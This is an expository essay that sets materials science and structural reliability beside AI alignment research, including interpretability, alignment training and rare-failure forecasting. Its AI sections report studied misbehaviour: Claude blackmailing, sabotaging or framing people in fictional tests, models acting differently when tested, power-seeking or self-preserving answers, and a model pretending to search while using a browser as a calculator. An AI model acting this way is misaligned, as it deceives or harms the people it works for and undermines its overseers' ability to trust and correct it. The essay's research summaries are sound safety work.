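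The theory implies that anything that blocks dislocations makes a metal stronger. One obstacle is the boundary between grains, and in the early 1950s Eric Hall and Norman Petch found how strength depends on grain size d:

yield strength = σ₀ + k ÷ √d

For mild steel, typical values are σ₀ = 70 MPa and k = 0.74 MPa√m.

- **Grains 0.1 mm across:** 70 + 0.74 ÷ √0.0001 = 144 MPa.
- **Grains 0.025 mm across:** 70 + 0.74 ÷ √0.000025 = 218 MPa.

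Reducing the grains to a quarter of their size, for example by careful rolling, therefore makes the steel about 50% stronger without changing its composition.

The usual explanation is that dislocations pile up at the boundary and push on the next grain. A larger grain holds a longer pile-up, so the push grows with stress² × d. If the next grain yields at a fixed push, the stress needed is proportional to 1/√d. Metallurgists still have to measure σ₀ and k, and some argue that other formulas fit the data equally well. The relation fails when grains shrink to about 10 to 20 nanometres across, and some metals get softer below that size.

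### A steel designed on a computer

Most useful alloys contain too many elements for anyone to map every combination. Ten elements form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which laboratories can study, but the possible mixtures of all ten are practically endless. Larry Kaufman and others developed a method called CALPHAD (calculation of phase diagrams) to deal with this:

1. Write a formula for the energy of each phase at any temperature and composition.
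2. Fit its constants to measurements, mostly on alloys of two or three elements.
3. For a new alloy, have a computer find the mixture of phases with the lowest total energy.

This works because interactions among four or more elements are usually small.

Gregory Olson, a materials scientist at Northwestern University, used such calculations to work backwards from the required properties. His company QuesTek designed Ferrium S53 for aircraft landing gear, to replace steels that needed a toxic cadmium coating to prevent rust. The new steel had to match the old steels' tensile strength of about 1,930 MPa. Reaching that strength required carbide particles a few nanometres wide, which set the carbon content and the heat treatment. Rust resistance required about 10% chromium. But too much chromium or nickel would have stopped the martensite from forming properly, and coarse particles left over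 from the furnace would have made the steel brittle. The designers looked for a composition that met all these requirements, then melted prototypes and adjusted the composition.

S53 first flew in December 2010, on the landing gear of a US Air Force T-38 trainer, about a decade after the design work began. QuesTek's next steel, Ferrium M54, took about seven years to enter use on the arresting hook of a Navy trainer. In 2011 the US government's Materials Genome Initiative put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years. Computed design therefore saved years, but testing took up much of the remaining time.

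In the American handbook of aerospace metals, the strictest strength value is the strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If engineers assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 tests and must use the lowest result, because the chance that all 299 samples fall within the strongest 99% of the material is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The samples must come from at least ten production batches. Fatigue and corrosion require separate tests.

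Machine learning has mostly sped up the search for candidate materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*, Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues (2026) report that data remain sparse for many important properties and that models often predict poorly for materials unlike those in their training data. They recommend combining machine learning with physical theory.

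### The case for a middle link in AI

For a language model, the corresponding chain runs from training data and method, through the internal representations the network learns, to behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment, defined as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, requires understanding the whole chain. Most alignment methods change the training data or the feedback a model receives, and so affect its structure only indirectly. Two networks can perform equally well in training yet compute their answers differently, and then act differently in a new situation. Tests can fail to reveal this difference if they resemble the training data.

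They also argue that perfect training data might not be enough. Their reasoning uses Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. Roughly, this favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the complexity of the solution. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the aligned one, but its λ is 10 lower.

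- **10,000 examples:** the misaligned solution loses 10 points for its errors and gains 92 for its simplicity, so it wins.
- **1 million examples:** it loses 1,000 points and gains 138, so the aligned solution wins.

The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. Developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so this is only a possible mechanism. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. Only the simpler solution generalised, so simplicity is not always a danger.

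One objection is that trial and error has worked so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that steam engines needed thermodynamics once rising pressures began to cause accidents. But Carnot's theory does not predict when a boiler plate will break, which weakens the example. Metallurgy partly supports both sides. In 1906 Alfred Wilm discovered by accident that an aluminium alloy hardens over several days at room temperature, and manufacturers were using it in airships before anyone could explain why. But nobody could have calculated the composition of S53 without knowing which structures make steel strong.

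Another objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found meaningful structure inside them, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

### Do neurons have single meanings?

To study structure, a researcher needs something like a grain, a part of the network that can be examined separately. Early studies found that many neurons, the obvious candidates, responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that one instead.

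Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are understandable. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, about 90% had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. These figures depend on how strong an output must be to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata also revisited an old image model whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons. Changing the architecture, while keeping the training data and model size the same, made at least 99% of that layer's neurons understandable. This is good evidence that developers can change a network's structure by changing how they build it.

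Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire tested whether descriptions of neurons predict which text activates them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a count of neurons that look meaningful, but it comes from one model, and random text is an easy comparison.

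In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still mean different things at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" sometimes for a password-cracking program and sometimes for the Gospel writer.

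Understanding each neuron may not be enough to understand a whole answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Explaining a single prediction would require accounting for the combined effect of all these neurons.

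Researchers can nevertheless use neurons to change a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adding a neuron's usual contribution steers a model about as well as methods that need extra training. They also tested methods for training models to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers could miss.

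### Which alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) directly studied how training affects behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and then compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned actions |
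|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, where the AI acts well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar situations, where the AI also reasons about its values | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training gave nearly the same score, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The test score alone did not show this difference, which is the problem that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe. Training on advice worked only if the advice was good. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

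Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model without relevant safety training relies on expectations about AI learned from its original training text. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues likewise found that training text about AI affects a model's choices. But Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, which limits their ability to predict the effects in new settings.

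Other Anthropic researchers are less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the best of many methods they had tried. Lindsey's team has shifted its main focus from explaining networks completely to more immediate safety work, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

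Meanwhile, AI agents are reducing the human labour that trial and error requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. This is strong evidence for the empirical approach when a problem already has a good test, but the agents had no way to optimise against a failure that nobody had measured.

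### Where the numbers stop

A metallurgist can calculate an alloy's phases from its composition and temperature, and estimate its strength from the size of its grains. Both calculations rely on measured constants, but these carry over to new pieces of metal. For language models, researchers have formulas linking training data to internal structure only in simplified cases. They can measure how structure affects behaviour, for example by changing a neuron, but they have no formula for calculating a rate of deception from a network's structure.

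The complexity measure λ is one candidate for the role that grain size plays in alloys, since researchers can estimate it for a trained network. But it measures how complicated a solution is, so an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same value.

The percentages in *Teaching Claude Why* link training directly to behaviour, but a developer who changes the data has to measure them again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to quantify which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This could make behaviour easier to predict from training, even if the structure that connects them remains poorly understood. Steelmakers had similarly useful tables of the hardness each heat treatment produced, but they needed a new table for each new steel.

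## Safety margins and the probability of rare failures

Steel made to a good recipe still varies in strength, and nobody knows exactly how much weight a floor will carry over 50 years. Engineers long allowed for both uncertainties with a factor of safety, the strength of a part divided by the load it has to carry. In the second half of the twentieth century they learned to estimate how often a part with a given factor would fail. AI developers now want similar estimates for misbehaviour so rare that it may not appear even once in a million test conversations.

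### A number set by judgement

The steel floor beam that passed its design check had a permitted stress of 24,000 psi and would deform permanently at 36,000 psi, a safety factor of 1.5. Navier used factors of 10 for wood and more than 3 for iron chains. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, Galambos (1972) explains that such factors evolved from research and past successes and failures, and express the profession's judgement of what is safe most of the time. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) calls it odd that engineers today calculate stresses to within 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%.

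During the Second World War, aircraft designers began to treat loads and material strengths as random quantities that they could describe with statistics. Soon afterwards, British and American civil engineers each set up a committee on structural safety, and both committees had at least one member who had worked on aircraft. The British committee reported in 1955 and the American one in 1956.

The engineer Alfred Freudenthal had already proposed a statistical treatment of safety in the 1940s. In *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure*, Freudenthal (1956) outlined how to calculate a factor of safety from the expected variation in loads and strengths and the costs involved. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he went further and called for engineers to use the probability of failure instead of a single safety factor. If strength and load both vary, the ratio of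 strength to load varies too, and a single factor only roughly marks where the range of ratios lies.

### The reliability index

Suppose a part has a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, in any unit. Its factor of safety is 1.5 and its average margin is 50. If strength and load vary independently, the reliability index is

(mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(SD of strength² + SD of load²)

where SD is the standard deviation. The table compares two such parts, on the assumption that both quantities follow normal distributions.

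| | Variable steel and loads | Uniform steel and loads |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of safety | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SD of strength | 15 | 7.5 |
| SD of load | 12 | 6 |
| SD of margin | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Reliability index | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Probability of failure | about 0.5% | about 1 in 10 million |

Halving the variation makes failure nearly 50,000 times less likely, although the factor of safety is the same.

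An engineer can estimate means and standard deviations from a modest number of measurements. Turning the index into a probability is harder, because the probability depends on how often extreme values occur. *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems* (Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes loads with a Gumbel distribution, which produces very high values more often than a normal distribution does. If the loads in the table follow a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the first part's probability of failure roughly doubles, and the second part's rises to about 5 in 100,000, nearly 500 times the figure in the table. The index is therefore useful for comparing designs under one set of assumptions, but the probability it implies becomes less trustworthy as failures get rarer.

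### How codes chose their targets

The Eurocode's target reliability index for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years. This is equivalent to 4.7 over a single year, or a yearly failure probability of a little over one in a million. The 50-year target is 3.3 for structures such as farm buildings, where a collapse would do little harm, and 4.3 for structures such as grandstands.

No experiment can show what the target reliability should be. Extra material costs money but reduces the expected loss from collapses, so code writers could in principle look for the level of safety that minimizes the total cost. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety describes this approach in *Target Reliability*, but says it works mainly where economic losses matter more than deaths and injuries.

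Code writers mostly relied on experience instead. Galambos reasoned that American steel structures built to the AISC specification since 1921 had brought no serious and consistent complaints, so their probability of failure must be acceptable. That made it possible to calibrate a new code to the old one:

1. Collect measurements of how strengths and loads vary.
2. Calculate the reliability index of parts designed to the old code.
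3. Choose a target close to the values that were typical of those parts.
4. Adjust the new code's factors until designs of many kinds come close to the target.

In 1980, Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues set target reliability indices for American buildings in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. The targets were about 3 for floor and snow loads, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. The earthquake target was low because existing designs had a low index for earthquakes, not because anyone had decided that such collapses mattered less.

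The resulting codes replaced the single factor with several. For a steel beam, American engineers now typically multiply the permanent weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, and count on only 90% of the nominal strength. Suppose the total load is 100:

- **80 permanent, 20 variable:** required strength = (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) ÷ 0.9 = 142.
- **20 permanent, 80 variable:** required strength = (1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 80) ÷ 0.9 = 169.

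One method in the 1969 AISC specification required 170 in both cases. The new rule allows a smaller margin for the first beam because engineers can predict the weight of a concrete slab much better than the weight of a crowd.

Calibration gives new designs roughly the safety that people had already accepted, but it can't show whether the old codes were wastefully cautious. Safety also still varies a good deal between designs. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* found that the average reliability index was generally above the target, but that many designs fell below it. Köhler and colleagues calculated averages slightly below the target, but this difference is small compared with the scatter between individual designs. Code writers also still rely on judgement. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (2022) reports that the Eurocode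 committees for particular materials generally still don't calibrate their formulas this way, probably because the method seems too complex.

### Errors the calculation leaves out

The main criticism of these probabilities is that they omit gross human error, such as a misplaced decimal point, missing bolts or an effect the designers overlooked, as in several bridge collapses. Suppose such an error cuts the mean strength of the more uniform part from 150 to 100 in one structure out of every 1,000. Half of the affected structures will fail, so the overall failure rate will be about 1 in 2,000, or about 5,000 times the calculated rate. Using even more uniform steel would not help, but catching half the errors would halve the rate.

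The usual reply is that quality control has to deal with gross errors, and the calculation covers only what remains. Beck and colleagues agree that well-designed, well-built and well-maintained structures do not typically fail because an unusually high load meets an unusually weak part. But they point out that quality control is imperfect too, so engineers should not treat it separately from the calculation. They modelled structures in which several members share a load and an error or accident can remove one of them. On average, the damage lasts half the interval between inspections, and a high load may arrive in that time. When such damage was more frequent, more inspections were worth paying for.

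A calculated failure probability of 1 in 10 million therefore describes a structure without gross errors. The actual failure rate depends on how well people check the work.

### The rule of three

Testing the finished product avoids this problem, because a test can reveal mistakes that nobody thought of. The difficulty is the number of tests. Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n successes, set this chance to 5%:

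1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

According to the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

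The trials must be independent and represent real use. If a million test prompts are slight variations on 1,000 originals, they may support a bound closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in a million. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that trials are not independent when a model uses memory or tools, since an early task can affect later ones.

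### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA applied similar arithmetic to systems such as flight controls. Their example is a program allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, testing a single copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement would take three times as long, without a failure.

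Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fit a curve to the failure rate as testers find and fix bugs. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

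The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If each of two versions fails on 1 input in 100,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only 1 in 10 billion. But experiments suggested that separately written programs do not fail independently. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, joint failures are 1,000 times as common. Testers can't rule that out without running the huge number of trials they were trying to avoid.

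Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose a tester initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t ÷ (t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and raising that chance to 99% takes 99,000 hours of failure-free testing. Knowing how the developers wrote the program can justify more confidence, but it is hard to say how much. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically claim "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is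 difficult to demonstrate that way.

These results show that the safety record of such software before use cannot establish a failure rate as low as 1 in a billion. They do not imply that the software is unsafe.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Language models offer testers more information than a simple pass or fail. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses today may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened:

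1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can calculate this from the model's own word probabilities, or ask the same question many times.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
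4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood or wind in a century. The largest of many random values often follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot. In the invented example below, the tester has 1,000 prompts. The exponent of p shrinks by a third from the first row to the second, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again in each later row.

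| How rare the prompt is | Probability of the behaviour | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67 (0.2%) | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78 (1.7%) | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

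The average error across all combinations was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because the probabilities were often tiny. For example, forecasting 1 in 10 billion when the true probability is 1 in 10 million makes little difference if there are few queries.

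If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single prompt was especially dangerous.

They also forecast how often a developer's instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

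All these results assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ, for instance because attackers adapt. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

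The forecasts can be wrong for two reasons. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, and the test may contain no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, but a deployment that receives a million prompts will include about 100. No forecasting method can correct for this if the common prompts give no information about the rare ones.

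Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to make the forecast from one to the other more accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Without safeguards, though, the training could make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%.

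This resembles choosing a more uniform steel, which makes a calculation more reliable without changing the formula. The evidence is limited to models of up to 8 billion parameters and to kinds of prompts covered in training.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. If testers make a certain kind of prompt 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, they count each failure on it as a thousandth of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling to compare models that were all more than 99.9% accurate on very easy tasks. The models' estimated failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which an ordinary test would need a very large sample to detect.

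Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, borrowed a related method, subset simulation, from engineering reliability. It reaches a rare event in stages:

1. Test a few hundred random prompts and keep the worst 10%.
2. Generate new prompts similar to those, and keep only the ones that do at least as badly as the worst 10% did.
3. Find the worst 10% of this new group, and repeat until the failure itself is common.
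4. Multiply the proportions. Five stages of one in ten give a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while answers are still being generated, by devoting more samples to those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

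An estimated failure probability still depends on the prompts used to calculate it. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially, and the estimates changed a good deal when they used a different generator. They warn that the results are meant for comparing models and do not show how often a failure will happen in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Structural engineers estimate realistic loads by weighing the contents of buildings and recording wind speeds. The closest equivalent for a language model is a record of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a record. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves.

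Replaying real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise, which matters because a language model, unlike steel, may behave differently when it is being tested. A separate model that looked for signs of testing labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real ones.

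Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For the kinds of misbehaviour that a conventional set of difficult prompts also tested, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time when a rate changed by at least half between models, compared with 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its largest error was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, which developers may be able to fix.

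The rule of three still applies to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this, as in importance sampling. This could still miss a failure that depends on a new model having abilities or tools its predecessors lacked, because the old conversations may never require them.

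## Failures beyond the tested range

Several times, bridge engineers trusted a type of bridge that had worked for years, then built a longer or more slender one that failed. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents in which several famous bridge failures followed this pattern. Developers rely on past experience in a similar way when they test a new model on old conversations.

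### Five trusted kinds of bridge

Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates failures, describes the cases that Sibly and Walker singled out.

| Bridge | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | The beams twisted and buckled sideways |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron framework | Wind blew down the highest spans |
| Quebec, 1907 | Steel cantilever (arms reaching out from the piers) | Compressed members buckled |
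| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension bridge | The deck oscillated in the wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Hollow steel box girders | Thin plates buckled |

Engineers at the time accepted each of these bridge types. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not a lack of strength as judged by the usual design method. In each type, an effect that had been too weak to matter much in early bridges grew as the bridges got larger, until it determined whether they stood. The masons' rules ignored stress in the same way, but no mason built anything large enough for stress to matter.

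The Dee Bridge is the simplest example. Founders seldom cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so the builders joined several end to end to span 95 feet and added wrought-iron ties for safety. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* explains that the ties squeezed the beams lengthwise, and that the slim top edge of a beam buckled like a column. By Euler's formula, a column three times as long buckles under a ninth of the load. Eight months after the bridge was finished, workers added five inches of gravel to the deck, and the bridge gave way under the next train, killing five people. Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), reports that the government inspector disliked this type of bridge but had approved this one, largely because so many others seemed to be working.

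The box girders failed because of another neglected condition. Their plates were not perfectly flat, and welding had left stresses in them. Under the safe theorem, an engineer can ignore such stresses in a ductile frame, but only if nothing buckles first.

The Quebec Bridge was designed to have the longest cantilever span in the world, at 1,800 feet. Each of its main compressed members consisted of four steel ribs joined by light diagonal bars, and nobody had tested members like these. The engineers also made a plain mistake when they lengthened the span from 1,600 feet without updating the weights, and one part of the bridge weighed 30% more than they had assumed. In August 1907, the bend in one member grew from ¾ inch to 2¼ inches in less than two weeks while the engineers argued about whether it had been there from the start. The bridge then collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.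 When investigators later tested third-scale copies of the members, the rivets holding the diagonals sheared and the copies buckled.

The Tay Bridge fits the pattern less well. None of its spans was longer than existing ones, and its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force it may have met. A later study of photographs suggests that trains had also shaken its loose joints until parts broke from fatigue. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, examined 23 major accidents and found that human errors of various kinds were the main cause. This is compatible with Sibly and Walker's view, since extending a design too far is also an error, but it makes extrapolation only one cause among several. A sample of accidents also can't show how often engineers enlarge a design successfully.

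### Tacoma Narrows

Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since at least 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures and stiffened the decks of his bridges with deep frameworks and diagonal cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s engineers hardly thought about wind-driven motion, and over the following decades they left out the stiffening to make bridges lighter and more elegant.

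Leon Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State with a slender deck. Its ratio of span to depth was similar to that of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had stood since 1931. But the Tacoma bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the New York ratio, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. A heavy deck steadies a suspension bridge because it pulls the cables tight and is harder to set moving, so the Tacoma bridge lacked much of what kept the older one still.

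Engineers had warnings before the Tacoma deck failed. The Golden Gate Bridge rippled slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge swung enough to put it in danger. Engineers added cables to such bridges but couldn't agree on where to attach them, because they did not fully understand the motion. In 1940 a 42-mile-per-hour wind tore the Tacoma deck apart. A moving deck changes the force of the wind on it, which can increase the motion. Calculations for a steady wind leave out this effect.

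The investigators concluded that the design had followed accepted practice. The main cables survived, with about 500 of 8,700 wires broken, so a larger safety factor for the cables would not have saved the deck. The replacement bridge had stiffening frameworks. The collapse also prompted research into how wind moves long, slender structures.

### A failure every 30 years

Consecutive dates among the five are 28 to 33 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation, and suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. In the early 1990s Petroski extended the pattern and speculated that a dramatic failure would come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers.

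No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed, but in June 2000 London's Millennium Bridge, a new footbridge, swayed so much that it closed after three days. A Paris footbridge, the Passerelle Solferino, had closed on its opening day the year before. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had ignored this force because it had rarely mattered, although crowds had made road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987. In Petroski's account, once the footbridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Before the Paris bridge opened, testers had 150 people dance on it but did not discover the problem.

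Petroski counts the footbridges as fulfilling the forecast. They fit Sibly and Walker's explanation, because a neglected force became decisive in lighter, longer bridges, but they were not the type of bridge forecast and neither fell down. Petroski also excludes the 2007 Minneapolis bridge collapse, which killed 13 people, because it was caused by undersized connecting plates rather than a new kind of behaviour. The forecast is hard to refute if a closed footbridge counts and a fatal collapse can be excluded. Finding five accidents about 30 years apart is also unsurprising when there are 143 to choose from.

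The claim about extrapolation is much stronger because it has a physical explanation that engineers can check for each bridge, but it doesn't predict when a failure will happen. Petroski's *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports that the collapses followed growing spans, greater slenderness, more confidence in analysis or smaller safety factors. At least one of these conditions is probably present in most periods of successful building.

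### Why a smooth loss can hide a jump

A neural scaling law can predict a larger model's loss well even when the model's performance on a particular task is surprising. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independent of the others.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 in a million |
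| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

More than two thirds of the fall in loss happens before the model solves 1% of the problems. A developer who looked only at the score would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a sudden rise.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described many such rises and called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the rises might be a mirage, because a smoother measure, such as the probability of each token, often improves steadily, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The table shows how this can happen. But the smoother measure can serve as a warning only if someone knows in advance what to measure, and users still care whether the whole answer is right.

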